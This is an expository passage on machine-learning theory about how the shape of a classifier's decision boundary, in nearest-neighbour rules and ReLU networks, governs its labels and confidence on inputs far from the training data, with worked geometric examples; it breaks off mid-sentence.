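# How the shape of a classifier's decision boundary affects its behaviour outside the training data

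## Decision regions and what lies outside the training data

A classifier is a function that gives every possible input one label from a fixed list. A training procedure usually selects this function from a large family of candidates so that it reproduces the labels of a finite set of examples, the training data. The function also labels inputs unlike any of those examples. A program trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of a bridge, or random noise, as a cat or a dog, and may assign that label a high probability.

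A classifier divides the whole input space into regions, each with one label. The training data constrains this division only where there are examples. Elsewhere, the labels and the classifier's confidence in them depend on the shape of the regions: whether each is a single piece, whether its edges are straight or curved, and how sharply they turn.

### Scores, regions and boundaries

Most classifiers work in two steps. They compute a number for each label, its score (neural-network papers often write "logit"), and then choose the label with the largest score. Treat an input as a list of *d* numbers, so that it is a point *x* in *d*-dimensional space, and write $f_k(x)$ for the score of label *k*. The decision region of label *j* is the set of inputs at which its score exceeds all the others:

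$$C_j = \{x \in \mathbb{R}^d : f_j(x) > f_k(x) \text{ for every } k \neq j\}$$

*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) gives this definition, which has become a standard one.

To turn scores into probabilities, most neural networks apply the softmax function:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{f_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Confidence is the value of $p_j$ for the chosen label. With two labels, scores of 2 and 0 give a confidence of about 88%, and scores of 10 and 0 give 99.995%. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order because the exponential function is increasing. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) uses this fact in a proof. The decision regions are therefore the same whether one compares scores or softmax probabilities. Multiplying all scores by five moves no boundary but raises the confidence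 in this example from 88% to 99.995%, so two classifiers can give every input the same label and still differ greatly in confidence.

The decision boundary is where regions meet. Between two labels *i* and *j*, it lies where $f_i(x) - f_j(x) = 0$. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes this set as a hypersurface of dimension *d* − 1, which is a curve if the inputs fill a plane and a surface if they fill three-dimensional space. With three or more labels, only part of this set belongs to the boundary, because two scores can tie while a third is higher. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) define the boundary by labels alone, as the set of points for which every neighbourhood, however small, contains inputs with different labels. This definition also works for methods that compute no scores.

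### Words for shape

A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays inside it. In the plane, two separate discs together form a region that is not connected. A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside. Discs and half-planes are convex, while a horseshoe is connected but not convex. A region is star-shaped, a weaker condition than convexity, if it contains at least one point from which the straight segment to every other point stays inside. A plus sign is star-shaped because its centre is such a point, but it is not convex because a segment between the tips of neighbouring arms leaves the region. A ring is connected but not star-shaped.

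Strictly, a region is star-shaped if it contains a point that can be joined to every other point in the region by a straight line that stays inside it, but papers do not always use the term this way. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) calls a network's region for ships star-shaped because most of the straight lines between pairs of test images stay inside it.

Connectedness can also depend on how much of the space one looks at. For example, a horseshoe-shaped region appears as two separate strips in a square window that leaves out its bend. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) therefore define connectedness within a bounded set as well as in the whole space, and they construct a small network whose region splits into separate pieces inside a square.

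A region is bounded if some circle encloses it, and unbounded if none does. A disc is bounded, while a half-plane and the area outside a disc are unbounded. Because finitely many labels cover an infinite space, at least one region must be unbounded (ignoring ties). If there are only two labels, red and blue, and the blue region is bounded, then every input far enough from the origin is red. The usual way to examine this distant behaviour is to follow a ray, a half-line from the origin in a fixed direction, and record the label and confidence along it.

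A piecewise-linear decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, like the sides of a polygon. A smooth boundary has no creases and changes direction gradually, as a circle or an ellipse does. A straight line is both piecewise linear and smooth because it is a single flat piece with no creases.

### Layers, ReLU and width

A neural network computes its scores in layers, each of which consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers coming from the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed activation function σ to the result. In the notation of Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, unit *i* of layer *l* outputs

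$$h_i^l = \sigma(w_i^l \cdot h^{l-1} + b_i^l)$$

The layers between the input and the final scores are called hidden layers. A layer's width is the number of units in it, and a network's width usually means the width of its widest layer.

The most common activation function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, σ(*u*) = max{0, *u*}, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The leaky ReLU, max{*u*, α*u*} with α between 0 and 1, multiplies negative numbers by α instead. A unit with two inputs, weights 1 and −1 and no bias computes 2 on the input (3, 1), and both functions leave that unchanged. On (1, 3) it computes −2, which the ReLU turns into 0 and a leaky ReLU with α = 0.01 turns into −0.02. The ReLU also gives 0 on (1, 300), so its output is the same for both of those inputs. The leaky ReLU gives them different outputs, and this affects what can be proved about connectedness.

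Each such unit puts a crease in the input space, here along the line where the two inputs are equal. Stacking layers adds more creases, but the result is still a piecewise-linear function whose pieces are polyhedra, as Huchette and colleagues explain. The boundary between two labels is therefore made of straight pieces too. Softmax is curved, but it changes only the confidence and doesn't move the boundary. Smooth activation functions give smooth scores and, with two labels, almost always a smooth boundary.

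The last layer normally has no activation function, so the scores are linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer, and each label's region is convex in the space of those outputs. If label *j* has the top score at two points, then at any point on the line segment between them, each score is a weighted average of its values at the two ends. The weights are the same for every label, so label *j* still has the top score. The regions may not be convex in the space of the original inputs, because the earlier layers transform those inputs nonlinearly.

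### Three meanings of "outside"

Suppose a training set has two blue points, at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and two red points, at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The segment between the blue points crosses the segment between the red points at the origin. No classifier that fits all four points can make both regions convex, because the origin would then belong to both. For the same reason, no straight line separates the colours.

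Extrapolation means labelling inputs outside the training data, and researchers use "outside" in at least three ways. The geometric one relies on the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training points. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, write it as the set of weighted averages of the training points, with no negative weights:

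$$\mathrm{Conv}(X) = \Big\{\sum_i \alpha_i x_i : \alpha_i \geq 0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1\Big\}$$

The convex hull of a set of points in the plane is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. For the four training points, it is a flat diamond with one point at each corner.

"Outside" can also be defined by distance. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) counts a test point as outside when its distance from the training points in its part of the decision tree exceeds a fixed threshold. This definition can easily disagree with the one based on the hull. The point (0.7, 0) is inside the diamond, since it is a mixture of the two blue points with weights 11/15 and 4/15, but the nearest training point is 0.8 away. The point (1.6, 0) is outside the diamond but only 0.1 from a training point. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization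 in Machine Learning*, discuss this kind of case and accept that a model may do better on a point outside the hull but close to the training data than on a point inside the hull in a sparse area. They still expect inputs outside the hull to be harder in most practical situations.

How far a new point lies from the training data also depends on how distance is measured. Grasselli and colleagues illustrate this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the data spread in each direction. In their example, a new point is equally far from two clouds of data by ordinary distance, but by Mahalanobis distance it is more than three times as far from the tighter cloud as from the wider one.

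In the statistical sense, an input is out-of-distribution if the process that produced the training data would rarely or never produce it. Suppose that process places points at random on the circumference of a circle. A new point then lies outside the convex hull of all the earlier ones with probability 1, as a drawing in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) illustrates, even though it is just as typical of the process. The centre of the circle is inside the hull once the sample surrounds it, but the process never produces it. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) therefore warns against treating everything outside the hull as out-of-distribution. The warning matters given the claim by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, that new data with more than 100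 dimensions almost always fall outside the hull.

The statistical sense of "outside the training data" is the hardest to apply, because four points are too few to determine a distribution. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) distinguishes inputs that the training distribution cannot produce from inputs that are extreme relative to the sample. A record flood, for example, may come from the same process as earlier floods and still be unlike any flood in the training data.

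### Why the data do not settle the rest

Many boundaries fit the four points. A circle of radius 1 around the origin, with red inside and blue outside, classifies all four correctly. So does a box from −2 to 2 horizontally and from −0.25 to 0.25 vertically, with blue inside and red outside. At (100, 100) the circle gives blue and the box gives red, and the training data provide no reason to prefer either.

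The construction generalises. Start from any scores that fit the training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and add to one of them the function

$$g(x) = c\,\|x - x_1\|^2\,\|x - x_2\|^2 \cdots \|x - x_n\|^2$$

Suppose we add a term to the score of a two-label ReLU network, equal to a nonzero constant *c* times the product of the squared distances to the training points. The term is zero at every training point, so none of the infinitely many possible values of *c* changes the training labels or the training error. With four training points, the term grows like the eighth power of distance, while the network's scores grow at most linearly, so the sign of *c* alone determines every label far enough out. If *c* is tiny, almost all new data close to the training points will keep their labels, and a test on held-out examples (data of the same kind, kept back from training) is unlikely to reveal the difference.

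Engelke and colleagues note that, in statistical terms, regions without data carry no information, so any guarantee about them needs an added assumption. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) likewise calls extrapolation ill-posed without an assumption about how the new input relates to the training data. Theorems exist for particular assumptions, but those assumptions always come from outside the training data.

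Real training procedures can produce models that behave differently outside the training data, even when the model design and data are the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, using production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They kept the model design and data fixed and varied choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed. In every application studied, the resulting models did equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which used changes such as noisy images or different groups of patients. These results show that the training data did not determine how the models behaved on the stress tests, but they do not show that boundary shape caused the differences.

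*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) describes how decision boundaries formed inside the convex hull of the training data extend beyond it. Researchers differ over which property of the classifier determines this extension. Some say it is distance, so that a new input takes the label of the training points nearest to it. Others stress piecewise linearity, because a boundary with finitely many flat pieces eventually stops bending, and its outermost pieces then determine all the distant labels. Those who favour smoothness argue that boundaries without needless folds extend more reliably. Burfitt and colleagues report that networks with smaller, smoother boundaries are more accurate on image tasks, though less consistently when the network design suits the data poorly. The argument for connectivity starts from a proof by Nguyen and colleagues that certain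 networks no wider than their input can only produce connected decision regions, whatever the data.

These positions differ on four questions. Does each decision region of a trained network form a single connected piece, or is that true only for special designs? Is ordinary test data already outside the training data in a sense that matters for accuracy? Does confidence rise or fall as an input moves away from the training data? When is the boundary still correct where it extends beyond that data?

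## Nearest neighbours: letting distance decide

In the early 1990s, engineers who used neural networks to diagnose faults in chemical plants argued over how classifiers behave outside their training data. A diagnosis program reads a plant's sensors and labels the plant's state as normal or as one of several known faults. In a 1990 paper, Mark Kramer, a chemical engineer at MIT, and J. A. Leonard criticised the use of backpropagation networks for this job. These are the layered networks described above, typically with an S-shaped activation function, and are named after the algorithm that trains them. Kramer and Leonard preferred classifiers that measure how far a new reading lies from known examples.

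Kramer (1992), in *Fault Detection & Diagnosis Using Neural Network Approaches*, compared the two on a small problem with two inputs and three classes (normal operation and two faults), each with 30 training examples. The backpropagation network separated the classes with hyperplanes, which are straight lines when there are two inputs, and tended to place them near the edge of a class. A small deviation in a reading from that class can then give it the wrong label. The lines also extend beyond the training data, so a reading from an unrecorded fault can still get the label of a known class.

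Kramer had a partial check for this. The network has one output per class, and training pushes the correct output towards 1 and the others towards 0. With enough examples, in the right proportions, and a large enough network, the outputs approximate the probabilities of the classes and should add up to 1. A sum far from 1 is therefore a sign that training data are thin in that part of the space, but the outputs can also add up to 1 where there are no data.

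Kramer's preferred alternative was the radial basis function network. Each hidden unit is centred on a cluster of training points, and its output falls towards zero as an input moves away from that centre. If no unit's output exceeds a cutoff such as 0.5, the input is far from every cluster, and the program can report it as novel instead of naming a fault. Checking the sum of the class outputs didn't help here, because it was about 1 almost everywhere, so the program had to use the distances to detect novelty. Kramer reported that elliptical units, whose shapes follow the local spread of the data much as the Mahalanobis distance does, detected novelty even better.

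Barnard and Wessels (1992), in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, accepted that the layered networks had behaved anomalously, but blamed a mismatch between technique and application. They connected this mismatch to whether an application requires interpolation or extrapolation. Their reply has some merit, because when a known fault grows steadily worse, its readings drift away from the recorded examples in a consistent direction, and a boundary that continues straight may label them correctly where a distance cutoff would reject them. When a new kind of fault appears, the cutoff is more useful.

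After this reply, Ozyurt, Camurdan and Sunol (1995) still listed poor extrapolation among the shortcomings of backpropagation networks in *Fault Diagnosis In Complex Chemical Processes Using Hierarchical Neural Networks*, and they tried elliptical networks as one remedy. Ordinary accuracy tests were unlikely to settle the matter. In *Practical Characteristics of Neural Network and Conventional Pattern Classifiers*, Lee and Lippmann compared eight classifiers, including backpropagation and a nearest-neighbour method, on two speech tasks and two artificial ones, and found statistically equivalent error rates on almost all of them.

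### One cell for each example

The simplest distance-based classifier is the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training point. An input *x* is closer to training point *a* than to training point *b* when

$$\|x-a\|^2 < \|x-b\|^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2\,x\cdot(a-b) > \|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2$$

The term ‖*x*‖² cancels from both sides of the first inequality, which leaves a condition that is linear in *x*. The inputs at equal distance from *a* and *b* therefore form a flat surface, the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. The inputs closer to *a* than to any other training point make up the Voronoi cell of *a*. Each cell is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex and has flat sides.

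A label's decision region consists of the cells whose training points have that label and the walls between those cells. The decision boundary consists of the walls between cells with different labels, so it is piecewise linear, like that of a ReLU network. Cells with the same label need not touch. A single red example surrounded by blue ones has its own separate red region. Unlike the narrow networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a nearest-neighbour classifier can divide the space into as many as *n* separate pieces, where *n* is the number of training points.

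Filling in the space this way has several advantages. A user can trace every label to the training example responsible for it. A new example changes labels only within its own cell, whereas retraining a neural network on one more example can shift the boundary anywhere. Finding the label also gives the distance to the nearest example, so a user can set a cutoff, as Kramer did, and decline to label anything beyond it. The main assumption is that inputs close to each other usually share a label, and a classifier that violated it near the data would also do badly on ordinary tests.

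In the four-point example from the previous section, with blue at (±1.5, 0) and red at (0, ±0.5), symmetry makes it enough to work out the upper right quarter of the plane, where the nearest blue point is (1.5, 0) and the nearest red point is (0, 0.5). The linear condition above then reduces to 3*x* < *y* + 2 for red. Over the whole plane, an input (*x*, *y*) is red when

$$|x| < \frac{|y| + 2}{3}$$

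The red region looks like an hourglass that extends up and down without end. It is 4/3 wide at the waist and widens by 2/3 for every unit of height above or below it. The blue region has two separate pieces, one on each side. The boundary bends only at the waist, at (2/3, 0) and (−2/3, 0). It crosses the midpoint of each side of the diamond-shaped convex hull at a right angle and continues in a straight line.

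### Far from the data

To find the labels at a great distance, follow the ray of points *tu*, where *u* is a direction of length 1 and *t* is the distance from the origin. The squared distance to a training point *a* is

$$\|tu - a\|^2 = t^2 - 2t\,(u\cdot a) + \|a\|^2$$

The *t*² is the same for every training point, and ‖*a*‖² stays fixed while the middle term grows. If *a* has a larger inner product with *u* than *b* has, then *a* is the closer of the two as soon as

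$$t > \frac{\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2}{2\,u\cdot(a-b)}$$

Far enough away in direction *u*, the nearest neighbour is the training point with the largest inner product with *u*, which is the one that lies furthest out in that direction. For almost every direction, that point is a corner of the training data's convex hull. A training point inside the hull has a bounded cell, so it is never the nearest neighbour at a great distance.

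Far from the training data, the directions in which a given corner of the hull is the nearest example form a cone. The distant part of the space therefore divides into cones, one for each corner, and each cone takes its corner's label. Examples in the interior of the hull don't affect the labels far enough out, however many there are.

In the four-point example, the largest inner product of a direction at angle θ to the horizontal axis is 1.5|cos θ| with a blue point and 0.5|sin θ| with a red one. The direction is therefore red when |tan θ| > 3. The red directions form two wedges, one pointing up and one pointing down, each reaching about 18.4 degrees to either side of the vertical. They cover about a fifth of all directions, although half the training points are red. The point (100, 100) is blue, as it was for the circle in the previous section.

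A ray can travel arbitrarily far before its label stops changing. A ray that moves 0.34 units sideways for each unit of height lies just outside the upper red wedge, so its final label is blue. But it starts in the red region and stays there until it reaches (34, 100). The hull is only one unit high, so someone who checked the labels along this ray out to fifty times that height would see only red.

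Suppose we add a fifth training point, a red one at the origin. Its cell is the small rectangle where |*x*| < 0.75 and |*y*| < 0.25. The boundary moves outwards by at most 1/12 of a unit, only where |*y*| is below 0.25, and the distant labels do not change. Now suppose the fifth point is instead blue and lies at (0, 1). It becomes a corner of the hull and puts the red point at (0, 0.5) in the interior. The upper red wedge vanishes, every input above *y* = 0.75 is now blue, and the two blue regions join over the top. The change is still confined to the new point's cell, but that cell is infinite. One mislabelled extreme example can therefore decide the label of a large share of the space, which weakens the argument from locality beyond the training data.

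Being the closest example also means less as the input moves away from the data. From (100, 100), the nearest blue point is 140.4 units away and the nearest red point is 141.1. Farther along that ray, both distances grow without limit, but the gap between them stays at about 0.7 units. Near the data, the nearest example may be several times closer than the others, and it is reasonable to expect it to resemble the input. Far from the data, the input resembles none of the examples, and the rule chooses a class based on a difference that is tiny relative to the distances.

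### Votes among several neighbours

The *k*-nearest-neighbour rule gives an input the majority label among its *k* closest training points, and the winning label's share of the vote can serve as a confidence. Far enough along almost every ray, ranking the training points from nearest to furthest is the same as ranking them from largest to smallest inner product with the ray's direction *u*. (The exceptions are directions in which two inner products are equal.) From then on, the *k* nearest points stay the same, and so does the vote share. An input a million units away gets the same confidence as one a thousand units away, and if the *k* outermost points in that direction share a label, that confidence is 100%. When *k* is greater than 1, points slightly inside the hull can also take part in the distant vote, since a training point does so in any direction where fewer than *k* others lie further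 out.

With *k* = 3, the four-point example has a confidence of 2/3 everywhere in the plane, because the vote includes every training point except the farthest and so always splits two to one. The predicted colours far from the data also swap. Far to the right, the farthest training point is the blue one at (−1.5, 0), which leaves two red votes against one blue, while the wedges that used to be red turn blue. Using three neighbours out of four is a poor choice, and it mislabels both blue training points, but for any *k* and any number of examples, the vote share stops changing far enough along each ray.

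Giving closer neighbours more weight need not lower the confidence either. Suppose each training point's vote is weighted by 1 divided by some power of its distance from the input. Far from the training data, the ratios between these distances approach 1, so the weights even out and the vote approaches the proportions of the labels in the training set. With the fifth, red point at the origin, three points are red and two are blue, so every distant input is classified as red, with a confidence that approaches 60%. If the weights fall off as fast as a Gaussian kernel, the nearest point determines the class instead.

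Distance-based classifiers therefore treat inputs far from the training data differently depending on whether they use one neighbour, three neighbours or a weighted vote of all the training points. None of them becomes less confident merely because an input is far away, since each uses only the relative distances to the training points. Kramer's cutoff works because it uses the absolute distance.

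### What the error bound covers

The best-known theoretical argument for nearest neighbours comes from Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*. They compared the rule with the Bayes error *R*\*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach even with full knowledge of the process that produces the data. With two labels and an unlimited supply of training examples, the error rate *R* of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule satisfies

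$$R^* \le R \le 2R^*(1 - R^*)$$

If the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong at most 18% of the time. Cover (1982) writes in *This Week's Citation Classic* that, in this sense, the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample.

The proof depends on the nearest training example moving arbitrarily close to an input *x* as the training set grows. Suppose *x* is blue with probability η(*x*) and red otherwise. If η is continuous, the nearest example is eventually blue with almost the same probability. The rule makes an error when the two labels differ, and the probability of this approaches 2η(1 − η). The best possible classifier always chooses the likelier label and makes an error with probability min(η, 1 − η). Averaging both quantities over the distribution of inputs gives the bound.

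Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the bound needs no conditions on that distribution. It still requires the new input and the training examples to be independent draws from the same distribution. If all the data lie within the diamond in the four-point example, no number of additional examples will bring a neighbour closer to (100, 100) than about 140 units. The first step of the proof then fails, and the bound gives no information about the label there. The theorem does cover inputs from the same distribution that fall outside the hull of a particular sample, but it bounds only the average error over all inputs, so the rule could do badly on the rare outlying ones without violating the bound.

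### Units, metrics and many dimensions

The rule also needs a way to measure distance, and the training labels do not supply one. Suppose that both coordinates of the four-point example are in metres, and someone converts the vertical one to feet. The red points are now at heights of 1.64 and −1.64, further from the origin than the blue points, and the rule produces a different map. In the original coordinates, red becomes

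$$|x| < 3.59\,|y| - 0.15$$

The red region is now in two pieces, and the blue region connects through the origin. The red wedges reach 74.4 degrees to either side of the vertical instead of 18.4, so red covers more than four fifths of all directions, and (100, 100) changes from blue to red. All four training points keep their labels. Practitioners usually rescale every input to the same spread before measuring distances. This makes the result independent of the units, but it is a convention and doesn't show that the inputs matter equally.

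Changing the metric has a similar effect. Manhattan distance adds the horizontal and vertical differences instead of measuring in a straight line. Under it, the red region of the four-point example widens from 1 at the waist to 2 at the height of the red points, then continues as an endless vertical strip of that width. Every ray except the two vertical ones therefore ends in blue. Distant regions depend on inner products and form cones under straight-line distance, but not necessarily under other metrics.

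Inputs with many dimensions bring a further difficulty, because distances between random points become nearly equal. If two points have *d* independent coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1, their squared distance is a sum of *d* terms, each with mean 1/6 and standard deviation of about 0.197. The sum has mean *d*/6 and standard deviation of about 0.197√*d*, a relative spread of about 1.18/√*d*. This spread falls from 84% in two dimensions to 1.2% in 10,000 dimensions, the size of a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels. The distance itself then varies by only about 0.6%, so among a thousand random training points, the nearest would be only a few per cent closer than the farthest.

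High dimension need not ruin the nearest-neighbour rule. If two classes differ slightly in every coordinate, the gap between a point's squared distances to them grows in proportion to *d*, while the random variation grows only as √*d*, so extra dimensions make the nearest neighbour more reliable. The rule becomes less reliable when most coordinates are irrelevant to the label, because their random variation outweighs the differences in the few that matter. Real images also have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, since neighbouring pixels are usually alike. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that proximity to the training set was a better guide to a network's accuracy than membership of the convex hull, which is some evidence that closeness stays informative. Still, the case for using distance is much stronger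 when there is a good reason for the choice of metric. One common approach is to measure distance between the features that a trained network computes instead of between raw inputs.

### Networks that become nearest-neighbour classifiers

Distance-based classifiers and backpropagation networks, which Kramer and his critics treated as rival techniques, coincide in one mathematical limit. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2023), in *Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification*, proved that when a network's width and depth both go to infinity, its activation function determines what kind of classifier results.

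Their starting point is an earlier result that, under certain conditions, training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to using a kernel method, which labels an input by a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights come from the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x, \tilde{x}) = \langle \nabla_W f(x; W),\ \nabla_W f(\tilde{x}; W) \rangle$$

where *f* is the network's output and *W* its weights. The kernel is large when a small change in the weights would alter the outputs for *x* and $\tilde{x}$ in the same way. Radhakrishnan and colleagues then let the number of layers grow. The outcome turns mainly on two averages, those of the activation function φ(*z*) and of its slope φ′(*z*), when *z* follows a standard normal distribution.

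| Average of φ | Average of φ′ | Examples | Classifier in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | (*z*² − 1)/√2 | label of the nearest training point |
| zero | not zero | tanh, sine | vote of all training points, weighted roughly by a power of 1/distance |
| not zero | any | ReLU, sigmoid | majority label of the training set |

A small calculation shows how depth can make a network classify by nearest neighbour. The activation function (*z*² − 1)/√2 turns a correlation of *c* between two inputs into *c*² after one layer, *c*⁴ after two, and so on. Take a new input whose correlation is 0.99 with one training point and 0.9 with another. After five layers the two correlations are 0.73 and 0.03. After ten they are about 0.00003 and 10⁻⁴⁷, so the first is larger by a factor of more than 10⁴². The tangent kernel contains further terms that shrink in a similar way. In the limit, the nearest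 training point outweighs all the others together, so the sign of the network's output matches that point's label even though the output itself tends to zero.

An infinitely deep ReLU network of this kind gives every new input the most common label in its training set, however close the input lies to an example with another label. The theorem excludes ties, such as the four-point example with two points of each label. Activation functions with a nonzero average include a borderline class, to which ReLU belongs, and the proof covers only the functions in that class that researchers have worked out individually. Without bias terms, tanh belongs in the second row of the table, but a suitable choice of bias moves it to the third.

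Of the three classifiers, only the weighted vote can be consistent, meaning its error rate approaches the Bayes error as the training set grows. It is consistent when the power of the distance equals the dimension of the data. Tanh and sine generally give a different power, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues constructed activation functions that give the right one, some of them simple cubic polynomials. They also tested these functions in networks of finite depth on 90 benchmark tasks with fewer than 5,000 training examples each, and searching over them gave better results than ordinary ReLU networks. So even on the training distribution, the nearest neighbour alone is not the best use of distance. The best version there is a weighted vote that follows the majority label far from the training data, as the calculation with weighted votes showed.

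The table describes the limit of infinite depth, so it does not show that trained networks in use are nearest-neighbour or majority classifiers. Real networks have finite depth and can behave completely differently. For example, Ko and Huo (2024) proved consistency for a classification rule based on wide and deep ReLU networks, the type that becomes a majority vote at infinite depth. The theorems of Radhakrishnan and colleagues also apply only to inputs on part of a sphere, all of length 1 and with no negative coordinates. On a sphere, the nearest training point is the one with the largest inner product with the input, which is also the rule for nearest neighbours at infinity, and an input cannot move away from the data along a ray. Rescaling every input to length 1 before classifying it gives all the points on a ray from the origin the same label. In the four-point example, this rescaling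 moves the training points to (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) and widens the red wedges from 18.4 degrees to 45 degrees on either side of the vertical.

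## Piecewise-linear boundaries and straight continuation

Unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, a trained neural network does not keep its training points. It applies the same fixed formula to inputs inside and outside the data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that the form of this formula determines how the network behaves outside the data. On their account, a network built from flat pieces extends its outermost pieces indefinitely, so it extrapolates correctly only if the true relationship also consists of flat pieces. It is provable that ReLU networks extend this way. The condition for correct extrapolation applies to networks that predict numbers, but a classifier can give the right labels under weaker conditions.

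### One affine map on each piece

Suppose we fix, for every hidden unit in a ReLU network, whether it passes on the number it receives or replaces it with zero. For a network with two hidden layers, the scores are then

$$f(x) = W_3\,\Sigma_2\big(W_2\,\Sigma_1(W_1x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

The matrices *W* hold the weights and the vectors *b* hold the biases. Each Σ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit whose input is positive and a 0 (or α, for a leaky ReLU) for every other unit. Multiplying everything out gives *Vx* + *a*, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). *V* has one row $v_k$ for each label, so the score of label *k* is $v_k \cdot x + a_k$.

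Inputs with the same on-off pattern form one piece of the input space. While the earlier units keep their pattern, the number reaching a unit is affine in *x*, so the inputs that switch the unit on fill a half-space. With *N* hidden units, each piece is an intersection of *N* half-spaces, so it is a convex polyhedron, possibly unbounded. There are at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of pieces is finite, and many patterns may never occur. In an example from Huchette and colleagues with two inputs and three units in one layer, three lines cut the plane into seven pieces instead of eight, because no input switches all three units off.

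A first-layer unit's crease is straight everywhere, but a second-layer unit's crease bends where it crosses a first-layer crease. Gaines and Bi (2026) note in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that these bent creases can meet themselves or consist of separate parts.

The decision boundary follows the same pattern. Within one piece, the boundary between labels *i* and *j* is the set where

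$$(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + a_i - a_j = 0$$

This set is flat, so the boundary can change direction only where it passes from one piece into another. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with the XOR task, in which the corners of a square have alternating labels. The four-point example is a rotated and stretched version of that task. The smallest of the paper's three XOR networks has three pieces.

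### Every ray ends in one piece

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ray in any direction stays within a single linear piece beyond some distance.

The proof uses only the convexity of the pieces and their finite number. If a ray left a piece and later returned to it, the piece would contain two points of the ray but not the whole segment between them, which is impossible for a convex set. A ray therefore visits each piece at most once. Since there are finitely many pieces, the ray must eventually enter one and stay in it.

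In that last piece, every score is a linear function of distance. With *K* labels, the highest-scoring label can change at most *K* − 1 times, so along every ray the label eventually stops changing. A ReLU network therefore can't reproduce a pattern that alternates without end, such as stripes one unit wide across the whole plane, though it can match any finite number of the stripes.

As with nearest neighbours, no single distance applies to all rays, because a ray almost parallel to a crease can travel arbitrarily far before crossing it.

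### Why confidence tends to 1

Hein and colleagues then worked out the confidence in the last piece. At distance *t* in direction *u*, the score of label *k* is $t\,v_k \cdot u + a_k$. Let *k*\* be the label whose score has the largest slope $v_k \cdot u$. Its softmax probability is

$$p_{k^*}(tu) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-t\,(v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot u \,+\, a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

If label *k*\* has a strictly larger slope than every other label, all the exponentials shrink to zero and the confidence tends to 1. If the gap between its score and the second-highest score grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, moving ten units further out multiplies the odds of *k*\* against the second label by $e^5$, or about 148. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, slows this growth, but the confidence still tends to 1.

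The theorem's one condition is that no piece has two identical rows in its matrix *V*. Two different rows give the same slope only in directions perpendicular to their difference, and these make up a vanishing share of all directions, so the result holds for almost every ray. If the two leading labels have identical rows in an unbounded piece, the gap between their scores stays fixed and the confidence levels off below 1. This happens wherever every unit in some layer outputs zero, because the scores are then constant. Hein and colleagues judged identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway, but they did not prove this.

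They also measured how far out high confidence appears in practice. They multiplied all the pixel values in images of uniform random noise by a factor, and looked for the smallest factor at which an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials per network, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN), and 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

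Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, because pixel values have a maximum. The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, so it doesn't directly apply to images. But when Hein and colleagues moved the scaled inputs back into the valid range, each of the four networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. The theorem doesn't explain that result, since a factor as small as 1.5 may not take an input near the last linear piece of its ray.

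*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) found the same pattern in a much simpler setting, with data from a two-dimensional distribution. All of its fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities on out-of-distribution inputs, while two Bayesian methods gave probabilities around 0.5. Results for high-dimensional inputs are more mixed. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues in which the predictions drifted towards a constant instead.

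### Distant labels depend on the weights

A similar calculation shows which label a ray ends with. A ReLU satisfies σ(*tz*) = *t*σ(*z*) for every positive *t*, and so does a leaky ReLU. At the input *tu*, the first hidden layer therefore outputs

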